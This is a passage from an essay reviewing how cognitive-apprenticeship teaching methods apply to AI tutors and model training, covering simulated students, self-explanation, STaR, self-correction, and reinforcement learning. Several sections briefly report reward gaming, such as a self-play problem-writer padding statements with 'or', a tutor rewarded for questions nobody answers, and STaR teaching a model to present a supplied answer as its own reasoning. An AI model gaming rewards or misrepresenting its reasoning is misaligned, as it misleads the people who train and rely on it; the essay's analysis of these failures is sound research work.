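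The models also adjusted their explanations more often for students who said they were confused than for those who answered wrongly (96% versus 54% for GLM-4-plus). A tutor should respond to students who say they are confused, but many students who are wrong don't know it, and Person and colleagues found that answers were the better guide. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on dialogues that showed the desired behaviour substantially improved the models' guidance, so some of this weakness comes from training.

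*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that most models were very good at inferring what a learner didn't know. In the experiment's puzzle, a learner moves down a network of points, collecting the reward at each one. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route they allow. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection.

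If the learner passes up a large reward one step away, she probably doesn't know about the connection to it. A teacher who reasons like this can value each connection x as

value of x = Σ P(K | route) · [best score with K and x − best score with K]

Here K is a set of connections the learner might know, and the sum runs over all such sets. A simpler teacher could reveal a connection between high-reward points whether or not the learner already knew it.

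Harootonian and colleagues gave models the same networks that people had worked on and checked which strategy best fitted the models' choices. For most models, the strategy in the formula fitted best. People split into a group that reasoned about the learner and a weaker group that relied on rules of thumb. People taught better after being asked to mark three connections the learner probably didn't know. The models also marked sensible connections, but this didn't reliably improve their teaching, so an instruction to "diagnose first" may help a model less than it helps a person.

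The puzzle removes nearly every difficulty described so far. Its learner never slips, guesses or gets help before choosing a route, so the route is reliable evidence of what the learner knows. Each round had a new learner, so there was no progress to track. The results count against the idea that models can't reason about what someone else knows, but they seldom get such good evidence in a real lesson.

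Developers often don't ask for an estimate of the learner's competence. In their October 2026 audit, Adak and colleagues found an explicit model of the learner's state in 20 of 88 tutoring studies, 14 of which used it to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine studies had the full sequence: an estimate of the learner, an explicit teaching policy, an action based on the estimate, and a measured outcome. The criteria for a full sequence didn't include feeding the outcome back into the estimate, which fading requires. One system in the audit, CogGen, already combines Bayesian knowledge tracing with cognitive apprenticeship.

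### How realistic simulated students are

Since real learners' results arrive slowly, developers often train tutors on simulated students. Developers can test simulated students at any moment, but the competence these students show may not resemble a real learner's.

A language model told to play a struggling pupil tends to follow explanations fluently without making that pupil's mistakes. In *StudentSim* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois instead trained small models on real learners' records. They first trained one model for each subject on many learners' records, because a single learner's records are too few. They then trained a separate copy on each individual's records, producing 60 simulated students.

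Yang and colleagues score a simulated student on two measures. Fidelity is how well its responses match those the real student gave to the same problems. In chess, this is the share of positions in which the simulated student chooses the move the real player made. Responsiveness is how often it changes a wrong response to the correct one after reading a tutor's guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim |
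|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Maia2, a program that predicts the moves of chess players at a given rating, scored 0.45 for fidelity but only 0.27 for responsiveness, because it can't process guidance. In one position, three real players made three different moves. Maia2 predicted the same move for all three, while StudentSim predicted each player's move correctly.

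The improvement in fidelity is large in chess but small in mathematics, where StudentSim's rate of matching the student's choice of answer was less than three percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's. Chess players leave thousands of moves on record, while the mathematics students each contributed about 150 training examples.

The responsiveness score is harder to accept as a measure of realism. A simulated student scores higher for reaching the correct answer, whether or not the real student would have. In chess and mathematics, another language model wrote the guidance, so the real students never saw it. A simulated student that understood every hint perfectly would score 1.0, although no real student understands every hint perfectly. Yang and colleagues reply that a tutor can learn nothing from a student who ignores guidance. That is true, but a tutor also has to learn which hints fail,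 and it will learn little about this from a student who takes up nine out of ten.

They also used a StudentSim model to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a position and a real player's bad move, then wrote guidance. The simulated player then chose again, and the reward depended on how much the new move improved on the old one, according to the chess program Stockfish. Two other checks lowered the reward if the guidance misdescribed the board or departed from the intended teaching style.

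Eight competitive players gave a total of 74 ratings of the guidance without knowing which tutor had written it. They found 90.5% of the StudentSim-trained tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student and 75.7% for the tutor before reinforcement learning. They rated guidance quality at 3.31, 3.08 and 2.99 out of 5, respectively.

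The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a realistic student. Only the StudentSim reward included the checks for board errors and teaching style, and these probably account for much of the gain in accuracy. The difference in guidance quality is more relevant to that benefit, but modest. The reward also used the general model of chess players, not a model of any individual, and nobody measured whether human players improved.

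StudentSim's most important limitation for fading is that it covers only one response to one piece of guidance. Yang and colleagues leave to future work how a student acquires, retains and forgets knowledge over many sessions. Their simulated player also revises its move with the guidance still in view, so its success shows what it can do with help.

### Human tutors misjudge learners too

Even good human tutors can't accurately judge what a learner understands, so it would be unfair to expect a model to do so. Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong reported in 2004 that tutors overestimated how much their students understood correctly and underestimated how much they misunderstood. Chi and colleagues attribute this to tutors judging students by their own, correct understanding of the subject.

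In *Does Teaching Experience Help?*, Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2011) tested whether experienced teachers are better at judging what a pupil understands. Twenty-one biology teachers and 25 biology students each tutored a seventh-grade pupil on blood circulation. Halfway through the session and at the end, the pupil drew the path of the blood, and the tutor drew the path they thought the pupil had in mind. The researchers scored the drawings from 0 to 11, where 10 or more meant a correct account.

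Halfway through, the pupils averaged 6.5 and the tutors' estimates averaged 8.1. By the end, the pupils had reached 7.9, but the tutors put them at 10.1, so the average tutor thought the pupil had understood. Among the tutors, the teachers were no more accurate than the students, whose estimates got worse as the session went on. Both groups grew more confident, but only the teachers had some idea of how accurate their estimates were.

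A tutor who overestimates a pupil will tend to remove support too soon. Yet human tutoring often works. VanLehn reviews the research in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* and concludes that human tutors and one class of tutoring programs behave quite similarly and are about equally effective. A tutor may therefore be able to give useful help without the accurate diagnosis that Collins and colleagues ask for. The reading teacher with her series of prompts only had to notice that a pupil was stuck and try the next one.

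This reply lowers the standard a model has to meet, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Even if tutor and pupil both believe the pupil has understood, someone still has to set a problem and let the pupil try it alone.

### Collecting better evidence

A tutor can ask for an unaided answer at any point in a conversation. In the earlier example, one such answer moves the estimate from 0.3 to 0.66 if it is right, or to 0.05 if it is wrong. A right answer is stronger evidence when the question is hard to guess. If people who lack the skill succeed only 5% of the time, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.89. With a four-option multiple-choice question, where one in four would guess correctly, it rises only to 0.61. A tutor that has just explained a method should therefore set a new problem that is hard to guess, and say nothing until the learner has answered. This takes lesson time,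 but it also gives the learner some practice.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, kept a running estimate of each learner's competence for five months. They ran a Python programming course in ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which gave answers only after a student had made a real effort. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

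Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing would have failed here. Students rarely got a program right at the first attempt, often because of a small error in syntax, so the method would have concluded that nobody ever mastered anything. Chung and colleagues replaced its yes-or-no skill with three quantities: where the student started, how high she could get, and how fast she was learning. Their program then worked as follows:

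1. It made a starting estimate from a survey, the student's earlier work and data from a pilot course.
2. After each problem, a language model counted the student's serious attempts, so that reformatting the code didn't count as an attempt. It also judged whether she had used the chatbot to understand the problem or just to get the answer.
3. The program held many possible versions of the student's state and gave more weight to those that fitted this evidence.
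4. It simulated different sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and set the first problem in it.

At the end, the students took a written exam with no digital devices. Among the 770 students analysed, those given adapted practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (p < 0.05). Beginners gained about 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

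This is good evidence that a program can estimate competence from conversations and code well enough to be useful, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimates were. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, and in a mediation analysis, extra time and effort accounted for nearly all of the gain. Suitable problems may simply have kept students working. The comparison group got problems in a fixed order, so a simple rule that raised the difficulty after each success might have done as well. The program adapted the problems but not the chatbot's help, so the trial didn't test fading.

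### A limit of principle or of practice

If a hint is enough for anyone to succeed, a learner's success after it can't show whether they could have succeeded without it. Neither a more capable model nor a human teacher can get around this limit. It matters most in training, because a judge that reads only transcripts in which the tutor helped with every answer often can't determine whether the tutor should have helped less.

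The other limits are practical. A product can save a learner's unaided results from one session to the next. A short problem at the start of each session, before any help, would show what she has practised or forgotten since the last one. She could still get help from someone else in the room, but so could a student doing homework for a human tutor.

Developers who want to fade hints mostly lack data on how often learners without a skill succeed with each level of hint, and on whether learners who succeed with a small hint can then manage alone. A tutoring product could collect this data by sometimes giving learners a similar problem without hints after they answer one with hints. Its developers would need many learners, and would have to accept that some would get the second problem before they were ready.

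## Articulation and reflection: learners explaining and comparing their thinking

Articulation has learners put their reasoning into words, which can show a tutor how they reached a right answer and not only that they reached it. In reflection, learners compare their reasoning with an expert's or another student's.

Articulation and reflection are things the learner does. A chatbot's long reasoning trace may be a good demonstration, but displaying it does not make the user explain or compare their own thinking. In the early transcripts behind DesignMentor, the coders found no articulation or reflection in ChatGPT's sessions.

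Collins (1989), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship and Instructional Technology*, argues that learners can use unspoken knowledge only in situations very like the one where they acquired it, and that putting it into words lets them use it elsewhere. One example is "thrashing", moving around in a problem without getting closer to the goal. A student who knows the word can learn to notice thrashing in other subjects and do something about it.

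### Schoenfeld's three questions

Schoenfeld's students also solved problems in small groups while he acted as a consultant. He typically asked them three questions:

1. What are you doing?
2. Why are you doing it?
3. How will success in what you're doing help you find a solution?

Suppose a group has spent ten minutes putting a sum of fractions over a common denominator. The students can easily say what they are doing, and they might say they are doing it because that's how you add fractions. The third question, how this will help them solve the problem, is harder. Finishing would leave them with a long numerator that they don't know how to simplify. They may realize this as they try to answer, without Schoenfeld telling them anything about the solution.

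The students gradually came to expect the questions and began asking themselves, so Schoenfeld could stop asking. Supervised fine-tuning could easily teach a model to ask the same three questions, but teaching it when to ask them is harder, because a learner halfway through adding 1/2 and 1/6 doesn't need to justify her strategy.

### Whether explaining helps people learn

Much of the evidence concerns self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight college students talk through worked physics examples, which listed the steps without giving reasons for them. The four students who later did best at solving problems averaged 82% and had offered 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had offered 2.8.

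Stronger students may explain more, so this doesn't show that explaining helped them. A companion report, *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, adds that the good students were better at noticing when they hadn't understood something, which usually led them to explain it. The students who most need to explain may therefore be the least likely to start.

Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, tested whether prompting students to explain a text to themselves would help them understand it. Fourteen eighth-graders read 101 sentences about blood circulation and explained each one, while ten others read the text twice. According to the text, the septum divides the heart into two sides, one of which pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. One student added that the septum is "like a wall" and stops the blood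 from mixing, neither of which was in the text.

Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the other. On the hardest questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Within the prompted group, the four students who explained most gained 33 points on those questions, compared with 17 for four who explained little.

But the prompted students studied for much longer, averaging 2 hours 5 minutes against 1 hour 6 minutes. The experimenters also asked them about the purpose of each part of the system, which may have directed their attention to what the test covered. Either difference could explain some of the extra gain.

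In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 adults the same amount of time, an hour, to practice calculus. One group only solved problems, another also chose explanations from a menu, and a third wrote explanations and received feedback from a language model. The groups did about equally well on the final test. On problems that didn't give enough information to find an answer, the writers' explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than those of the first group (p = 0.030), but the writers weren't significantly better at choosing the right option. They had solved substantially fewer practice problems, so explaining seems to have improved their explanations without measurably harming their problem solving.

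The benefit of self-explanation also depends on the kind of prompt. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists average effects from many experiments. Prompts to work out a concept improved learning by 0.87 standard deviations, prompts to justify something by 0.42, and prompts to think about one's own thinking by 0.19, though the last figure comes from only three results. Schoenfeld's second and third questions belong to the two weaker kinds, but his students answered them for a whole course. Most of the questions' value may come after learners start asking them on their own, which short experiments would miss. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate immediate benefits, but much more limited evidence of benefits in classrooms or after a delay.

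Learners can also explain the wrong thing. In 2009, Kuhn and Katz reported that middle-school students who explained their own predictions, which were often wrong, later did worse at drawing conclusions from evidence than students who hadn't explained them. A tutor should therefore be wary of asking a learner to justify 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/8. It would be safer to let her see that 2/8 is less than 1/2, then ask why adding the denominators gives the wrong answer.

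Learners seem to benefit more from giving explanations than from receiving them. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of small groups, in which students who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving such explanations rarely had a significant benefit. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an online experiment with language-model tutors, participants didn't reliably learn more when the tutor explained the correct answer than when it just showed it, even though they rated the explanations as more effective.

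### Paying for reasoning without paying for questions

A tutor rewarded for every question would ask too many. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research in which questions alone increased engagement without further gains in learning.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a tutor for children's science questions with two rewards. The first used a judge model to rate the child's question and the tutor's reply on a six-level scale of thinking, from remembering to creating, and was larger when the reply raised the level. The second used a program to check the reply for features, such as analogies and rhetorical questions, that had often preceded follow-up questions from real children. Neither reward depended on what the child said next, so a tutor could score well on both by asking questions that no one answered.

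Wang and colleagues' test was better than their rewards. It counted a lesson as a success only if a simulated child stated the target concept within four rounds and the tutor had used none of the key terms. The tutor succeeded on 50% of the 30 test questions after supervised fine-tuning and 63% after reinforcement learning, a difference of only four questions. When the researchers added a penalty for using the key terms, success fell to 43% and the tutor used the terms more often. They think the penalty conflicted with the reward for engaging language.

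The simulated child was also a large language model, whose training data presumably covered Rayleigh scattering, the reason the sky is blue. Questions about sunsets might lead the model to name the concept, but they can't give a real eight-year-old a term the child has never heard.

A better reward would count what the learner contributes. When Chi and colleagues counted self-explanations, they included only inferences that went beyond the text. They left out paraphrases and remarks such as "I understand", and they counted a repeated idea once. A judge model could apply a similar rule to a tutoring conversation:

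reward = a − c · q

Here a is the number of key ideas the learner states correctly before the tutor does, q is the number of questions the tutor asks, and c is a small penalty per question. For the sum of fractions, the key ideas might be that the totals look like n/(n + 1), that a few cases don't prove it, and that each term is a difference of two simpler fractions. Suppose c is 0.1 and the learner states all three. A tutor that asked four questions gets a reward of 2.6, and one that asked twelve gets 1.8. If the tutor asks "Do you understand?" and the learner just says yes, the reward drops by 0.1 because the learner hasn't stated a key idea. The list of ideas has to be fixed in advance, or the tutor could break one idea into ten and collect a reward for each.

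Model judges can probably grade explanations well enough for this. In the calculus experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1's scores agreed with a human consensus (weighted kappa of 0.78) about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other (0.70). Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues mildly discouraged long conversations by giving the tutor a bonus of 0.1 for ending early.

The learner must speak first so that they don't copy. In the calculus experiment, one participant had to explain why a function can be continuous but not differentiable at a point. The first attempt was "Because it is what it is", and the second mentioned a sharp corner. The system then displayed a model answer, and the third attempt repeated the model answer's first sentence almost word for word. A judge that read only the final explanation would give it full marks.

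Even this reward would encourage a tutor to draw out ideas the learner already had. Developers could instead reward the learner's performance on a later problem and keep only the penalty for each question, so that the tutor would benefit from asking for reasons only when it helped the learner. The tutor trained by Macina and colleagues learned to press students for justifications without a specific reward for doing so. But its student was a language model, and writing out a justification can help a model for a different reason than it helps a person.

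### Models that learn from their own explanations

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, were among the first to train a model on explanations it had written itself. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and their method had four steps:

1. The model reads about ten questions with written reasoning, then writes its own reasoning and answers for thousands of others.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer.
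3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps this reasoning too, but removes the answer from the prompt, as though the model had worked unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and use the new model to start again.

On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the trained model scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to answer directly. A model 30 times larger, also fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%.

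The third step most resembles what Chi's physics students did, since they explained solutions that someone else had supplied. It also trains the model to present an answer it was given as one it worked out, which matters for faithfulness.

STaR's filter checks only the answer, so with five options to choose from, worthless reasoning would pass about one time in five. Human learners also make mistakes when they explain. Among the eighth-graders who explained most, about 30% of the explanations were wrong, yet these students learned the most. A reader can discover a few sentences later that an explanation doesn't fit and revise it, whereas STaR trains the model to imitate faulty reasoning that passes the filter.

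*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes two methods that build on STaR. V-STaR also learns from wrong solutions, pairing them with right ones to train a second model that checks answers. Quiet-STaR has the model generate a short internal thought alongside each token it predicts. Zelikman and colleagues had already pointed out that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with what developers now call a verifiable reward.

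### When writing is part of the computation

STaR's arithmetic results show how a model's written steps differ from a report of its thinking. The first digit of a sum can depend on a carry that begins at the last digit. A model that answers at once must work out all the carries before it writes anything, whereas a model that writes out each column can handle them one at a time. After 16 rounds of STaR, the model got 89.5% of additions right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written steps.

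People, like models, write down intermediate results, but an explanation is meant to do more than store them. Chi and colleagues distinguish thinking aloud, which displays a person's problem solving, from self-explaining, which adds inferences and changes what the person understands. Writing out its steps may help a model get a better answer on that problem, but its weights stay the same until someone trains it on those steps.

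A tutor trained on simulated students could learn to ask for explanations that might help a person much less. When the tutor asks a simulated student to explain each step, the student may do better simply because it has written out more of the calculation.

A learner who has mastered a skill has less need to explain each step. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and common-sense questions. The models' reasoning traces grew longer as accuracy rose, then shrank while accuracy held steady. By the end of training, the models did about as well with their reasoning switched off. Singh and colleagues compare this to a popular account of human skill, in which people move from effortful competence to competence that needs no conscious thought.

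Two other results complicate this appealing comparison. As the traces shrank, the models got worse at the kinds of task they weren't being trained on, so the shortening may reflect narrow practice as much as mastery. The share of correct traces also fell while the share of correct answers rose. The scoring may explain part of this fall, because a trace that skipped a step didn't count as correct and shorter traces probably skip more. Singh and colleagues warn that length is only a surface feature of the text.

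Length is a poor measure of a learner's competence, because a beginner with nothing to say and an expert who no longer needs to spell out her thinking may both write little. A heavily trained model may also be a poor demonstrator, since it has stopped writing the steps a beginner needs.

### Post-mortems and abstracted replay

Schoenfeld followed his demonstrations with a "post-mortem" reviewing how he had found the solution. For the problem about polynomials with reversed coefficients, he left out most of the algebra and picked out two breakthroughs. The first was switching to examples that were easy to factor. The second came when the proof of his conjecture was getting messy and he stopped to ask what it means for a number to be a root.

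Collins and colleagues call a retelling of the critical decisions in solving a problem an "abstracted replay." Schoenfeld and his students took turns giving post-mortems of this kind, so the students could compare their decisions with his. The students explained how they had done their own homework, and the class criticized their methods.

Collins explains reflection with tennis. A coach can imitate a player's swing, or film it and play it back beside an expert's. If the player wears reflective tape on the elbow and wrist, the film can be an abstracted replay that shows only the moving points. Drawing the paths of those points gives a picture of the whole swing. A geometry tutoring program similarly drew the student's proof as a branching diagram, including the dead ends.

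A conversation with a chatbot already leaves a recording, at least of whatever the learner typed. A model could condense it into an abstracted replay and do the same with an expert's solution. To train it to do this, a developer would need examples that pair the two. For the sum of fractions, a record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Learner's attempt | Adds the first four terms and gets 96/120. Adds five and gets 600/720. Looks for a rule connecting 96 and 600, finds none, and starts on six terms. |
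| Expert's trace, shortened | Tries a common denominator and finds it getting messier. Goes back to one, two and three terms and gets 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Guesses n/(n + 1) and asks why it would be true. |
| Decisive difference | When the numbers became hard to read, the expert went back to smaller cases and the learner went on to a larger one. |
| Tutor's reply | Shows both outlines and asks where the learner and the expert first made different choices that mattered. |

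The tutor's reply deliberately leaves out the decisive difference, because stating it would do the reflecting for the learner. The developer can keep the difference in the record so that a judge can check whether the learner found it.

Deciding what belongs in the third row takes judgement. A learner who split each fraction into a difference straight away would also have departed from the expert's path, but would have finished sooner. In this attempt, reducing 96/120 to 4/5 and 600/720 to 5/6 would probably have revealed the pattern too, so the judge should accept more than one answer. A developer could test each candidate choice by changing only that choice and having a student model continue the attempt several times. If the model then solves the problem much more often, the choice mattered, at least for that model.

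The expert's trace should also come from someone who was really searching for the answer, since the comparison is about when to change course.

### Whether models correct their own mistakes

In many reasoning traces the model reviews its own work, which researchers usually call reflection. This reflection lacks the comparison that Collins and colleagues had in mind, because the model sees only its own attempt. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, but only by their rewards. Collins and colleagues say that comparing students' work helps them improve only if the comparison covers their processes as well as their products.

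In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to correct itself by having it answer a problem and then try again, without telling it whether the first answer was right. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections tended to produce a model that barely changed its answers. They then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for second attempts that improved on the first. Before training, the second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from about 53% to 41%. After the reinforcement learning, it raised accuracy from 60% to 64%. The model had learned to correct some mistakes, but its first answers had improved by about 7 points, more than the 4 points that second attempts now added.

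Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked at what reflective passages do in ordinary traces. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, marked every point where a model reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of these passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what a good problem solver would do.

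However, confirming an answer isn't always a waste, because if the first answer is right, a sound check can only confirm it. Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection also leaves out everything that happens before the first answer. A model that abandoned the common denominator and tried small cases before its first answer would have exercised the control Schoenfeld wanted to teach, but this wouldn't count as reflection.

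They also fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest traces raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than training on the shortest. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. But even the traces cut off after the first answer ended correctly, so the training data must have contained few corrections of wrong answers. The experiment shows that training on repeated confirmations doesn't teach correction, but it provides little evidence about what training on real corrections would teach.

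*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows a model that reached the correct answer, 49, and then got stuck in a loop confirming it.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check their work more effectively. A developer choosing traces for people to learn from can at least test each check directly, by removing it and seeing whether the rest of the solution would have gone differently.

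## Exploration: learners setting and solving problems alone

A learner who can solve every problem a teacher sets may still not know what to do without an assigned problem. In exploration, the last of the six methods, the teacher gradually withdraws help with choosing problems as well as with solving them. Collins and colleagues want the teacher to set a general goal and let students pursue the part that interests them, or change the goal if they come across something better. In one of their examples, students receive data on how teenagers spend their time and money, but no question to answer, and have to propose and test an explanation for the differences between groups.

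Students know that a textbook problem has a solution, and they can guess at the method its author intended. A problem the learner has found comes with no such clues and may turn out to be trivial or impossible. Suppose a learner who has solved the sum of fractions tries changing it. The series 1/(1·3) + 1/(3·5) + 1/(5·7) + … can be summed by the same method, and its first n terms add up to n/(2n + 1). The series 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + … looks just as simple but has no formula of that kind, and she will have to decide when to stop looking for one. Collins and colleagues want teachers to teach some strategies for making such choices before students explore alone.

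### Two meanings of exploration

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying varied actions to find out which ones earn a reward. A model that samples 64 solutions to an assigned problem is exploring in this sense, because an unusual approach may succeed and training can then make it more common. But the model isn't exploring in Collins and colleagues' sense, because somebody else chose the problem and decided what counts as a solution.

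A model that writes its own problems comes closer to exploration. But Collins and colleagues want learners to frame problems that are interesting as well as solvable, and it is much easier to reward a model for solvable problems than for interesting ones.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new abilities

Even on set problems, it is unclear how much exploring models do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Their measure was pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

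pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model (the model before training) solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises the rate for A to 90% and lowers the rate for B to zero. Averaged over the two problems, the chance of success in a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6% to 45%. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from over 99% to 50%, because the trained model can no longer solve B.

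Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They concluded that this training makes existing solutions more likely, an effect called sharpening, but doesn't produce new ones. Imitating a stronger model's traces did extend what a model could solve. Reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in games such as Go, but Yue and colleagues suggest that current methods may explore the much larger space of possible text too poorly to do the same.

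Several 2026 studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points but lowered the share solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more reliably. Newly solved problems, minus those lost, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang counted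 a problem as new if the base model had failed it in just eight attempts, so the true figure may be lower.

The change can also be concentrated in very few words. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write its own solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Some of these choices may resemble the control decisions that Schoenfeld demonstrated, but others, such as opening with "Alright", plainly don't. Forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

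Other researchers have found new abilities, usually after making the reward easier to reach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of problems that the base model never solved. Training with a more graded reward, then with all-or-nothing marks, produced a sudden jump from failure to mastery. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when the training problems were slightly harder than those the model could already solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base model's, whereas reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5. This doesn't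 show that reinforcement learning extends a model's range without help, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation does so.

*KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. The trained model's best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen, but sixteen may be too few for a fair test, since base models in the earlier work often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying it directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first imitated solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1.

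Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer because it depends on what the base model can do already. Take the sum of fractions again:

- If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, training can make its success more frequent.
- If it can split a fraction and can cancel terms but never does both in one solution, it has to learn to combine them.
- If it can't split the fraction at all, it first has to acquire that skill, probably from examples.

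In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work. This seems the most convincing account so far, and it fits the rule from Reflection's engineers that a behaviour which never occurs gains nothing. It also somewhat supports Collins and colleagues' view that learners need preparation before they can explore productively.

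### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to write programming problems and to solve them. Each problem concerns a program, an input and the resulting output. The model hides one of the three and then, as solver, tries to work it out from the other two, or from several examples if the missing part is the program. Running the code checks the answer, so nobody has to supply a problem or a solution. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for writing a problem is

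reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise 1 − s

A problem gets a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, and 0.5 if the model solves it four times. This formula gives the highest rewards to problems that the model almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say they want problems of moderate difficulty.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in programming then practised only on code, yet its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Larger models gained more. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

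Training in which models set and solve their own problems tends to stall. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review that covers later systems such as R-Zero and Agent0, cites a study in which training collapsed by default whenever problem filtering or reward accuracy failed. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the problems stop becoming more varied early on, and that standard vocabulary measures don't detect this.

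*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these failures. Its system had to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. For each theorem not yet proved, one copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem and another copy tried to solve it. When the reward depended only on difficulty, the problem-writer learned to join long statements with "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The solver had more problems to practise on, but they helped it less with the original theorems.

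To correct this, a third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each problem for relevance and clarity. The reward became the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. Suppose the model solves a convoluted problem 25% of the time and a clear one 50% of the time. Based on difficulty alone, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.5, so training favours the convoluted problem. If the Guide scores them 0.2 and 0.9, the rewards become 0.15 and 0.45, and training favours the clear one.

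After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts each. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The Guide's contribution was small. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with it and 65.5% without. Basing each new problem on an unproved theorem mattered more. A version with neither this nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

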